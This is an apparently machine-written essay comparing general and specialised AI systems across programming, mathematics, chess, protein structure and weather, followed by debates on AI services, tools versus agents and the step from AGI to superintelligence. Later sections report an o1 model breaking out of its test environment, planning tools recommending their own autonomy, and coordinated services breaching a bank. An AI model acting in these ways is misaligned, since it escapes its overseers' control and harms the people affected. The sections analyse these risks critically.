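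Two tasks can conflict when one model has to learn both. Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, and its error is θ² on task A and (θ − 2)² on task B. A model trained only on A would reach θ = 0, and one trained only on B would reach θ = 2, each with no error on its own task. The best compromise is θ = 1, with an error of 1 on each task. Researchers call this interference. A second parameter, used only for task B, would remove it, so a model with more capacity has less interference. If the one-parameter model is trained first on A and then only on B, it ends at θ = 2, with an error of 4 on A, compared with 1 under the compromise. This is forgetting, and the usual remedy is to keep mixing in examples of the earlier task.

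Experiments with real models show all of these effects. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combined a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist, each much stronger than the other in its own field. The combined model was more accurate on average across the two fields than either specialist. It kept most of each specialist's gains, but did not fully match either one in its own field.

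Some interference comes from avoidable imbalance in the training. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) used several specialists to teach one student model, which did no better than a student taught by the best single specialist. It gained especially little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. The feedback on following instructions varied several times more than the feedback on mathematics, so it dominated the changes to the student's parameters. Rescaling each field's feedback by its spread improved the result, mostly because this scaled down the feedback on instructions. In image generation, *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mixed tasks produced a balanced model that fell short of what was possible in some areas. The developers then distilled experts in those areas into the model.

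In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting directly by training Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model, on a mixture of 75 per cent protein tasks and 25 per cent general text. The model's score on 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, fell from 77.4 to 70.3 per cent, a loss of 25 correct answers. When they cut the share of general text to 15 per cent, the score fell by another five points, and the model did no better on the protein tasks.

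Lack of capacity is less likely to hold back the largest models. *Diffusion Precipitation Generation with Medium-range Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that Pangu-Weather, a specialised forecasting system from Huawei, has about 256 million parameters in total. That is about a thousandth of the 250 billion in Solar Open 2. Training data can be a tighter limit. Stockfish can evaluate as many chess positions as the computing budget allows, but researchers have to determine each protein structure by experiment, and Liu and colleagues had 84,658 protein chains to train on.

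### Programming

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three related systems. OpenAI trained the first, a general model called o1, by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the company made o1-ioi from o1 by adding more reinforcement learning on programming and a strategy written by people. The strategy split each problem into parts, had the model write thousands of candidate programs, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, and ranked the groups to decide what to submit. The later general model o3 had more reinforcement learning than o1 but no such strategy. The ratings below come from simulated contests on the site Codeforces.

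| System | Codeforces rating | Points at IOI 2024 (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi, without the strategy | 1807 | – |
| o1-ioi, with the full strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

The contest allows 50 submissions per problem. A random choice of 50 programs would have scored 156 points on average, so o1-ioi's strategy added nearly 60 points. Even so, o1-ioi was far below the gold-medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems and the same number of submissions. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation, which was enough for gold. In training, o3 had also learned on its own to check a fast program by writing a simple but slow one and comparing their outputs.

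This is good evidence that a general model can outperform a specialised one, but it does not show that being general was an advantage. Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points. The newer model, o3, more than made up that difference with the help of extra training, and the version tested on the IOI problems also had more recent training data. To isolate the effect of specialisation, OpenAI would have had to specialise o3 in the same way.

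Ficek and colleagues specialised a large general model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, for programming contests and ran it on the problems from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) before their public release. It scored 535.4 points, ahead of the best human contestant's 498.27. It kept to the contestants' limits on time and submissions, but the run was unofficial and the organisers did not supervise it.

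The same researchers also compared models on the 2025 problems with a single attempt at each. Their specialised version of Ultra scored 50.7 per cent, up from 45.5 before the extra training, but the general model GLM 5.2 scored 66.0. Ultra reached 502 of the 600 points through a procedure that submits ten different programs, returns the scores to the model, and repeats this up to five times. Such procedures also help models without special training. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached the gold-medal level on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model, by generating many programs and selecting among them. The best general models have therefore overtaken at least some models trained specially for programming, but a procedure designed for the contest still raises the scores of both kinds considerably.

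### Mathematics

Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). AlphaProof had trained itself to prove statements in a formal language, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one below the gold-medal threshold. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days.

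A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a version of its general model Gemini, with a reasoning mode called Deep Think, had solved five problems and scored 35 points. The Decoder reports that the model worked in ordinary language, within the contestants' four-and-a-half-hour sessions, and without outside tools. Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from OpenAI also scored 35.

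In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported full marks at the maths Olympiad. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants managed this. Deedy Das, an American investor, said that four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, scored the full 42 marks when he tested them. His results are weaker evidence. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents graded the models in his test, while the Olympiad's organisers graded the two Chinese entries.

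The problems change every year, so scores of 28 in 2024 and 42 in 2026 are not strictly comparable, and a current version of AlphaProof might get full marks too. The winning models also had special preparation, so in that sense they were not general. The 2025 Gemini system had received a selection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general advice on Olympiad questions, according to TechBriefly's *googles ai just aced a math olympiad* (2025). Still, these models did not need the problems translated into a formal language, and they worked much faster than the specialised systems of 2024.

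### Chess

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen had language models play 32 games each against chess engines of various strengths. No model could consult an engine. They estimated these ratings on the Lichess scale:

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN (specialised, about 4 billion parameters) | 2697 |
| Median FIDE master (a title two ranks below grandmaster) | 2470 |
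| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

General models are improving at chess. *LLM CHESS* (2025) estimated a rating of only about 758 for o3 at its low reasoning setting, but it used a different scale, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Newer models may play better. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro should score only about 5 per cent of the points against QUEEN, and the strongest engines are far better than QUEEN.

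QUEEN is a small general language model connected to Leela, a specialised chess network. Bhaskar and colleagues first taught it to answer questions about positions, repeating some earlier questions at each stage so that it would not forget them. They then improved it through seven rounds of distillation from its own analysis. In each round, QUEEN explained the positions after three promising moves, another language model combined these into an explanation of the original position, and Stockfish helped to weed out bad moves before QUEEN trained on what was left. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697.

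Much of QUEEN's playing strength depends on Leela, the chess network it contains. An early version had a rating of 1782 with Leela, but 514 when it received the position as a written list of pieces instead. QUEEN is therefore partly a case of copying a specialised program, in the sense of step 3. It also describes chess ideas less accurately than GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 2.8 out of 5 against Sol's 3.6, though Sol itself was the judge.

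### Protein structure and weather

Liu and colleagues asked four general models to write out, without using tools, the positions of the central carbon atoms in 180 proteins. They compared each answer with the real structure using TM-score, where 1 is a perfect match. Across three groups of proteins, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged between 0.15 and 0.22. A random path through space scored about 0.14, while the specialised program ESMFold scored between 0.75 and 0.90.

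This test partly measures whether a model can write hundreds of coordinates correctly, and it understates what general models can work out about proteins. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, gave four general models 12 recently released proteins with no close match among earlier structures. When Opus 5.5 had to say whether each part of the chain formed a helix, a strand or neither, it was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with at best 57 per cent for giving the same answer every time. It also had to name pairs of distant amino acids that touch in the folded protein. About 19 per cent of its pairs were correct, compared with 2 per cent by chance and about 37 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The older Opus 4.6 scored 54 per cent on the first task and 8 per cent on the second.

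Mungall and Joachimiak did not run AlphaFold on the same proteins, but they cite a test called PG-LLM, in which models rank variants of a protein by how well each variant works. The best general model beat most programs that use only the protein's sequence but scored below the leading specialised program.

Liu and colleagues built Calpha, which adds protein structure prediction to a language model, Qwen. Qwen takes as input the protein and features from ESM2, a specialised protein model. When a user asks for a structure, Qwen outputs a special token, and another specialised network, SimpleFold, turns Qwen's internal state into coordinates. Calpha scored 0.81, 0.64 and 0.90 on the full versions of the three test sets. ESM2 and SimpleFold connected directly, without Qwen, scored 0.82, 0.68 and 0.92. So far, adding Qwen has not made predictions more accurate, and predictions for long chains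 were worse, although differences in training may partly explain this. The hope is that Qwen's reasoning, or information from text about the protein, will one day improve the predicted structure, but nobody has yet tested this in Calpha.

In weather forecasting, the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) concludes that no system based on a language model matches specialised models at numerical prediction. This is a reviewer's judgement, so it is weaker evidence than the direct tests in chess and protein structure. In practice the two kinds of model do different jobs. Specialised models predict temperature, wind and other quantities on a grid, while *AFDBench* (2026) tests whether a language model can write the forecaster's discussion of such predictions.

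The size of a weather forecast alone makes it difficult for a language model to compete directly with a specialised model. AIFS, the machine-learning model of the European weather centre ECMWF, has a resolution of about 30 kilometres and 13 vertical levels, according to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026). That is roughly 7 million values for each quantity at each time step, and a language model would have to write them all as text.

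### Why the fields differ

Programs and proofs are text, and language models train mostly on text. This explains part of the pattern, since a weather map is not text. General models have learned a fair amount about protein sequences, which are strings of letters, but a protein's structure is a set of points in space. Chess doesn't fit this explanation, because a short string of symbols describes a position completely, and the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on such strings learned to play like a grandmaster.

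Checkable answers made reinforcement learning possible in mathematics and programming, but answers in other specialised fields can be checked too. Stockfish can check a chess move in a fraction of a second, researchers can check a predicted protein structure against laboratory measurements, and anyone can check a forecast once its date arrives. Chess was not among the first specialised skills that general models mastered, so ease of checking cannot be the deciding factor.

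The amount of computation that search requires explains more about chess. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, AlphaZero's network for judging positions was rated 1992 on its own and 2470 when it could search through 400 simulated continuations per move. Leela gained 440 points in the same way. An engine needs little computation to search, whereas a language model has to generate tokens for every line it considers. But this difference doesn't explain why QUEEN, which also analyses in words, is about 500 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Search doesn't explain the other fields either, because ESMFold predicts a structure without trying out long sequences of moves.

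Another possible explanation is that general models do best where their developers have trained them most. Chess offers some support for this. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older and otherwise modest model, had a rating of 1755 in the comparison by Ruoss and colleagues, who left out GPT-4 because it had struggled in earlier tests to finish a game without illegal moves. GPT-4 was more capable overall but worse at chess, so greater general ability did not guarantee the specialised skill. Training aimed at chess can also improve a small model considerably, as QUEEN shows. The explanation remains an inference because companies seldom publish what their models train on, but it fits programming and mathematics, where they have invested heavily.

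If it is right, a developer could narrow the gap in chess fairly easily by having Stockfish evaluate enough positions and training the model on them alongside enough other material to keep it from forgetting its other abilities. Protein structure and weather would be harder because the data come from experiments and observations, and the model would also need a way to produce coordinates and grids directly, as Calpha does by handing over to SimpleFold.

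## The case for keeping abilities in separate specialised systems

Calpha uses a specialised network for the final step of predicting a protein's shape, and some researchers think advanced AI should keep dividing work this way. K. Eric Drexler expects many specialised services together to do everything people want from an AGI. Yann LeCun argues that specialised systems perform better, and Anthony Aguirre argues that powerful tools are safer than an AGI.

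### General capability from many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that advanced AI is better understood as a collection of services that perform tasks than as a single mind pursuing its goals. Translation is one such service, and checking contracts or designing circuit boards could be others. He calls a collection that would cover practically every task "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS).

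Nobody could build a service for every task in advance, so Drexler's collection of services includes some that develop new ones. Suppose a hospital wants to forecast how many beds it will need, and no existing program does this. Some services could turn the request into a specification and collect records of past admissions, while others train and test a forecasting model. The hospital then has a new narrow program, and the collection has gained an ability without any single program becoming general.

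AI research also consists of tasks, so services could speed up the improvement of AI itself. Drexler contrasts this with one opaque agent that rewrites its own program. He thinks such agents will become easier to build, but will probably appear after services have already reached a superintelligent level, when the agents would have less to offer.

A simpler version of the idea is to combine existing programs. To make a video, a manager program could pass work between a language model that writes the script, a speech program that reads it aloud and an image generator that illustrates it. Engineers could test and replace each part separately, and nobody would have to train one model to do everything.

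Whether such a collection counts as an AGI depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system with its built-in tools, and a sufficiently broad collection would qualify under that approach. Drexler's subtitle, "Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence", suggests that he would agree. He accepts that all the abilities could be available together, but not that a single agent must have them all.

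A single language model now translates, writes programs and solves Olympiad problems, and companies such as Upstage train separate specialists and then merge them into one model. Drexler's scheme can accommodate this, because he defines a service by what it does, not by how it is built. But if the same model provides a hundred services, they are separate only in their instructions, and a fault in the model may affect all of them.

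### Whether the coordinator has to be general

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed these ideas with Drexler several times and accepts many of them. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) expects that AI services will be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. For example, a program might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as people do. In a later debate, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he begins by observing that AI has already met several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected.

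Ngo's main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a single agent.

His example of a task that does not divide easily is writing his essay about Drexler. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. If one service interpreted the ideas and another wrote the essay, they would have to exchange most of their information.

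Ngo objects to the requirement that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how the modules communicate. He does not object to modules themselves. He thinks people are not clever enough to design the best arrangement, and that systems which learn their own internal structure already perform better. Without this requirement, one could call each lobe of the human brain a "service", and the term would imply nothing about safety.

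People use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so it may be wasteful to build them separately into every system. Suppose that each of 100 tasks needs ten units of training, nine for a shared understanding of language and everyday life and one for the task itself. Training 100 separate systems from scratch takes 1,000 units, but training a single system takes only 109. The saving is much smaller if the tasks have little in common, and interference between tasks can offset it.

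Something also has to decide which services to use. The selectors discussed earlier only sort questions by field, but opening a new factory would require a coordinator that can divide the project into tasks, notice when a result looks wrong and revise the plan months later. Ngo thinks this coordinator would need a broad understanding of the world. He expects Drexler to reply that it could be made of limited services. They would then disagree about whether such a coordinator could compete with a single planner.

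In practice today, the coordinator is usually a language model, the most general part of the system, which supports Ngo's point. Developers have evidently found a general coordinator convenient, though this does not prove that a coordinator must be general.

### Whether people are general

LeCun thinks the idea of general intelligence is mistaken because human intelligence is itself specialised. He tries to show this with the example of an infant whose optic-nerve fibres a surgeon has scrambled. In an interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he made a related argument by counting the rules that a visual system might have to learn.

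If each nerve fibre is either on or off, two fibres can produce four patterns of signals. A rule classifies every pattern as inside or outside some category, so there are 2^4, or 16, possible rules for two fibres. Three fibres can produce eight patterns, which gives 256 possible rules. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so there are 2^1,000,000 patterns and 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. The visual cortex can compute only a minute fraction of these rules.

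This count shows that people are not universal learners, but it applies equally to machines. Most of these rules have no pattern that would allow a shorter description, so a computer could store one only as a list of 2^1,000,000 answers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If being general requires being able to learn any such rule, nobody can build a general system.

The scrambled nerve is a more useful example because it shows what specialisation gains. An artificial network with a connection from every fibre to every cell could learn as well from scrambled fibres as from ordered ones, but it would have to learn from experience which fibres were neighbours. The brain's wiring already reflects the normal order of the fibres, so the brain learns better than such a network from a normal nerve, though worse from a scrambled one.

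The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that in December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, publicly accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he regards the brain as an approximate Turing machine (an idealised computer that can carry out any computation), so he thinks it could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. LeCun had pointed out that people are bad at chess, but Hassabis found it more remarkable that they could invent the game with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

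Both can be right about chess. In principle, a person with enough paper could carry out a chess engine's program by hand. If the engine examined a million positions before each move, and the person needed a minute for each position, one move would take almost two years. In Hassabis's sense, a person can therefore do everything the engine does, but would lose to it in any actual game.

A few months later, LeCun and three colleagues replied to Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that the limits on people's time, memory and attention are what matter in practice. They say that even Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, is good at chess only by human standards. They want the field to replace AGI as its goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI), which could learn to exceed people at any task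 they can do and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure an SAI by how quickly it acquires new skills.

### Folding proteins and folding laundry

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the same AI system should not fold both proteins and laundry. Their main reason is that resources are limited. If a developer divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the share for each approaches zero. They see the same trade-off in biology, where an organism with traits for several environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them. They also cite interference between tasks in machine learning, and they attribute AlphaFold's dramatic progress to its design and training for a single scientific problem.

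The argument about energy is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that work on one task does nothing for the others. Each task's share of the energy would approach zero if there were infinitely many unrelated tasks, but an AGI needs only a finite, though large, number, and many of them use the same faculties, such as reading and planning. Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, but these cannot show that specialised systems are better at the problems people actually have.

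The comparisons in the previous section support Goldfeder and colleagues in chess and protein structure, but not in competition mathematics. Extensive training in mathematics might explain why the general models did so well there, but that would support specialised training rather than separate systems, because the models kept their other abilities.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry might match the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. Some large models already work partly like this, using only some of their parameters for each input. So their case is mostly about how to organise a capable system internally. It is compatible with step 4 of the argument that an AGI would have narrow programs' abilities, as long as the AGI calls or copies those programs or develops specialists of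 its own.

SAI is also a more ambitious goal than Competent AGI as Morris and colleagues define it. SAI would have to be able to surpass people at every task they can do, whereas a Competent AGI only has to equal the median skilled adult at most of them. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called for systems with a model of the world, consistent memory and the ability to plan. A system with these broad faculties could be powerful and hard to control even if nobody called it general.

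### Powerful tools without AGI

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues against building AGI on safety grounds. He is most concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. An automatic auction bidder is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, a small language model is general but not very capable, and AlphaGo is extremely capable at one game. Aguirre considers systems with two of the properties riskier but potentially manageable. He would prohibit systems with high levels of all three until people had the scientific understanding and institutions to build them safely.

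This leaves what Aguirre calls "Tool AI", which need not be narrow. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes it as a combination of narrow AI, general-purpose AI at about the level of an average person, and guaranteed human control. A developer might use half of the available computation to train a general model and the other half to make it excel at a narrower range of tasks. Aguirre would rather give such tools to biologists and doctors than replace them with AI, though he admits that some cures would take longer to find.

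Aguirre also thinks developers could combine tools into larger systems, citing Drexler's services as an example. No single component would be close to an AGI, but the whole system would be highly general and capable. People would have to be able to understand what the components send one another, even if a less readable format were more efficient.

But this larger system already has two of Aguirre's three properties, so its safety depends almost entirely on limiting its autonomy. He wants people to make the important decisions and developers to guarantee the limits on what the system can do by itself. A guarantee would state the probability of a failure and justify that figure, as engineers do in other safety-critical industries. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Such proofs are currently feasible only for fairly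 short programs and simple properties.

It may also be difficult to increase one property without the others, as Aguirre acknowledges. A self-driving car, for example, needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably, even though driving looks like a narrow task. It needs to know what a child is likely to do when a ball rolls into the road.

### Competition between tools and agents

A tool recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person, whereas an agent carries the action out. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will usually outcompete tools, partly because people are slow. If a person's decisions take up a fraction h of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if a human supervisor accounts for half of the delay in a stock-trading system, even an infinitely fast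 program can only double the system's speed, while a rival firm without a supervisor doesn't have this limit.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", human players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players chose among moves the program suggested. Branwen writes that from about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, sometimes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

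Trading and chess are favourable examples for Branwen, because in both fields speed matters or the results quickly show who was right. The same formula gives a different result when the human decision is a small part of the work. If a drug trial takes five years and a committee reviews the plan for a week, removing the committee saves less than half a per cent of the time. A company might well keep the committee for safety.

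Branwen also argues that agents can be more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to collect and how long to think about a problem. He offers a short proof that an agent is never worse than a tool, since it can always decide not to act and then function as a tool. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The perfect selector discussed earlier depends on a similar assumption. An agent that chooses badly can do worse than the tool it contains.

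*Tools want to become agents* describes how a planning tool might recommend that it be allowed to act on its own. Someone asks the tool for the best way to reach a goal with the available resources. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may be to let it act. The person can refuse, but would then knowingly choose a less effective plan, and a competitor might accept the recommendation.

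*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that companies are already building agents because their customers want them. It also argues that developers cannot simply decide to make capable models passive, and cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests.

Aguirre does not expect companies to resist this pressure voluntarily. He proposes legal limits on the computation used to train and run AI, and strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even without proof of fault. Strict liability would apply to systems with all three dangerous properties, while weak, narrow or passive systems could qualify for an exemption. Systems made of separate parts may take more engineering than one large network, but he thinks the limits on computation would make them the practical choice.

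Branwen agrees that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there. His argument is therefore a strong objection to relying on the market but a weaker one to Aguirre's proposal, which depends on governments being able to enforce such limits everywhere. Ngo thinks nobody should count on that, because people are generally bad at global coordination. According to his summary of Drexler's position, AI services could make coordination and surveillance much easier if governments had the will to use them.

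### One set of goals or many

Aligning an AI system means making its goals match what people intend. If one agent has every ability, a mistake in its single set of goals can affect everything it does. A separate translation service has a more limited objective, such as translating the document in front of it, and influencing events next year would not help it meet that objective. It is also much easier to check whether a service has met such an objective.

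Drexler points out that a system made of rational agents need not pursue any single goal. Suppose three services vote on plans A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. By two votes to one, they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores could produce these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. So the system as a whole does not maximise anything, even though each service is consistent.

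A system can be dangerous without a single consistent goal. A company's departments often want different things, yet the company can still expand and drive its competitors out of business. Ngo also expects competition to make a collection of services more like one agent. If a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or another's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The services may then merge into one system with an open-ended goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it a more relevant threat than the others.

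Ngo nevertheless believes that a superintelligence made of services is significantly less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified agent. He concludes, with less confidence than in his other claims, that safety researchers should concentrate on the unified agent because it is more dangerous. For example, if the risk of catastrophe were 50 per cent from a unified agent and 5 per cent from a system of services, reducing the first by a tenth would remove five percentage points, while reducing the second by nine tenths would remove only four and a half. The conclusion depends heavily on the figures. If the risks were 30 and 10 per cent, the same proportional reductions would remove three and nine points, and research on systems of services would be the better choice.

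### Joining harmless abilities

A collection of services can also be dangerous even when each one is useful and fairly safe by itself. For example, a company could use one program to find security flaws in its own software, another to write persuasive marketing letters and a third to make payments. Using only their existing abilities, a coordinator with access to all three could break into a bank's network, persuade an employee to approve a transfer and move the money.

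Testing the services one at a time would miss this danger, and testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A collection of 100 services contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Drexler recognises the general problem. He lists ways services could help people build dangerous agents or do harm directly, and calls for further study of the conditions under which a system of services would begin to behave like an agent.

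Keeping abilities separate therefore helps only if they also stay separate in use. If any customer can connect the three programs in an afternoon, the company that sells them has not prevented the combination. It would have to restrict who can use them together, or monitor the tasks the coordinator sends them.

Some abilities are dangerous without any such combination. Yampolskiy remarks that an AI does not have to be general to be dangerous and only needs to be superior to people "in a few strategic domains". He does not name these domains, but virus design is a plausible one. Aguirre would apply stricter rules to an expert system for virology even if it were narrow and passive.

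Limits on computation alone would probably not stop anyone from building a specialised program for designing viruses. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4, so a similarly specialised virus-design program might fall far below any limit meant for AGI. It would have no goals of its own to align, and the main safeguard would be to control who can use it.

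## When superintelligence can be analysed together with AGI

Step 5 of the argument is that an AGI would be partly superhuman from the start, and that one can therefore analyse ASI alongside it. Partial superhumanity is not enough to support that conclusion, because an ASI has to be far above human level at virtually everything. People who discuss the two together usually rely on at least one of four reasons: a machine's abilities may reach human level at different times, developers can speed up and copy software, an AGI might soon build an ASI, or the two may be equal by definition.

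### Abilities that reach human level at different times

If "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every mental skill, a machine does not qualify until its weakest skill reaches that standard. Its other skills may have passed it years earlier and kept improving. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), an entry in a wiki about the future of AI, therefore predicts that the first human-level machine will be much better than people at many skills.

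An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose general intelligence consists of four abilities, each measured by how fast the machine works compared with a person producing work of the same quality. The machine reaches human speed at the four abilities in years 0, 4, 7 and 10, and its speed at each doubles every year. Under a definition that requires all four, AGI arrives in year 10, but under one that requires only three, as a definition based on "most" tasks might, it arrives in year 7.

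| Ability | Year it reaches human speed | Speed in year 7 (three of four) | Speed in year 10 (all four) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0 | 128 | 1,024 |
| Translation | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| Programming | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Planning | 10 | 1/8 | 1 |

Both machines are superhuman in some abilities. Suppose each is given a project with four stages, one for each ability, and each stage would take a person 25 days. The machine of year 10 finishes in about 28.5 days instead of 100. It calculates 1,024 times as fast as a person, but it finishes the project only about three and a half times as fast because planning takes it 25 days. The machine of year 7 needs 228 days, more than twice as long as the person, because planning alone takes it 200. If a person did the planning, the two would finish in 53 days.

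A system that is superhuman at some parts of a job is not necessarily superhuman at the whole job. Performance can also be uneven within a single task. Go programs that could beat the best professionals have lost to much weaker players who found a flaw in how the programs played.

The example also shows how long the gap between AGI and ASI might be. Suppose an ASI has to be 100 times as fast as a person at all four abilities. A hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100), so planning, which doubles in speed every year, reaches that level about 6.6 years after year 10. The lead in calculation doesn't shorten this gap. If planning speed doubled every month, the gap would be less than seven months, and if planning stopped improving at human speed, the system would never become an ASI.

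The figures depend on the invented dates. If all four abilities had reached human speed in the same month, the first AGI would have been about as fast as a person at everything. The measurements discussed earlier show that present systems have very uneven abilities, so different abilities will probably reach human level at different times. Speed is also an unusually convenient measure, because an ability such as tact is hard to express as a multiple of the human level.

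One could call a machine human-level once its strengths make up for its weaknesses, without waiting for its weakest skill to reach human level. AI Impacts finds this definition hard to make useful. If the test were how much a company would pay for the machine, a microscope might already count as superhuman, though it has no agency or superior cognitive ability.

### Speed, copies and shared experience

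Genewein and colleagues list advantages that software has over brains and that grow as computers improve. Language models can already process several books in seconds, and with more computing power they can run faster or work through more lines of reasoning at once. Operators can pause a program, move it to a newer computer or restore it from a backup. They can also copy it without educating each copy, as Gubrud noted in 1997.

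Copies can pool their experience too. If a thousand copies of a medical program each spend a day with different patients, developers can train the next version on all thousand days. If the copies are identical, developers can also average the changes that each copy's experience would make to its parameters. People have to pass on what they learn by talking and writing, which is much slower. However, Genewein and colleagues note that records of somebody else's decisions are not always enough to learn how to make such decisions. A record might show that a doctor ordered a scan but not what about the patient prompted her to order it.

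Software also has disadvantages. Analogue hardware, which is closer to how brains work, could in principle use less energy than digital computers. Genewein and colleagues also report Neil Lawrence's argument that people benefit from communicating slowly, because it forces them to form compact concepts and good models of one another. A machine that can exchange enormous amounts of data may have less need to do this. Training on human writing seems to give language models many of these concepts anyway, but it is unclear whether this is enough.

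If these advantages are as great as they seem, a large number of AGIs might amount to an ASI, which has to outperform tens of thousands of experts. Thirty thousand experts working for ten years would put in 300,000 years of work. If an AGI ran at 100 times human speed, 3,000 copies could put in the same amount of work in one year.

However, this only matches the quantity of work. The experts in the comparison are specialists, and an AGI may be no better than a median person at their subject. A median person who cannot follow a proof in advanced geometry may still be unable to follow it with a hundred times as long to think or with 3,000 identical colleagues. Extra copies also cannot speed up work that has to happen in sequence.

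Genewein and colleagues think that large enough groups of AGIs would probably be superhuman at least in quantity, but they regard it as an open question which problems such groups could solve. Groups of people gain from having members with different skills. Current groups of AI agents often consist of one general model given different instructions, so they gain mainly by working in parallel. An AGI's uneven abilities would also carry over to a group of its copies. Thousands of copies of the machine of year 10 would be extraordinary at translation, even if they were fairly ordinary at planning.

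The number of copies also depends on their price. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can do what a person does at any cost from AI that can do it at a human cost. Suppose the first AGI costs $100 million a year to run and does the work of someone who earns $100,000. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively in their view, that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed task by a factor of four each year. At that rate, the thousandfold gap would close in about five years, since 4⁵ is 1,024. Until then, AGI would exist, but nobody would replace an ordinary office with copies of it. AI Impacts also points out that the early system might be much slower than a person.

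### From AGI to ASI through automated research

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that AI could become superintelligent quickly. He wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion." The philosopher David Chalmers took up the idea in 2010. If they are right, AGI and ASI may arrive so close together that there is little point in studying them separately.

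Good's argument started from a machine well beyond AGI as most of the definitions discussed earlier describe it. Under those definitions, an AGI only has to match the median person at most cognitive tasks, and the median person cannot do AI research. How much the first AGI could contribute to research would therefore depend on its capability profile. In the four-ability example, the AGI of year 10 programs eight times as fast as a person, which would help a laboratory a good deal, but it can plan experiments no faster than a person.

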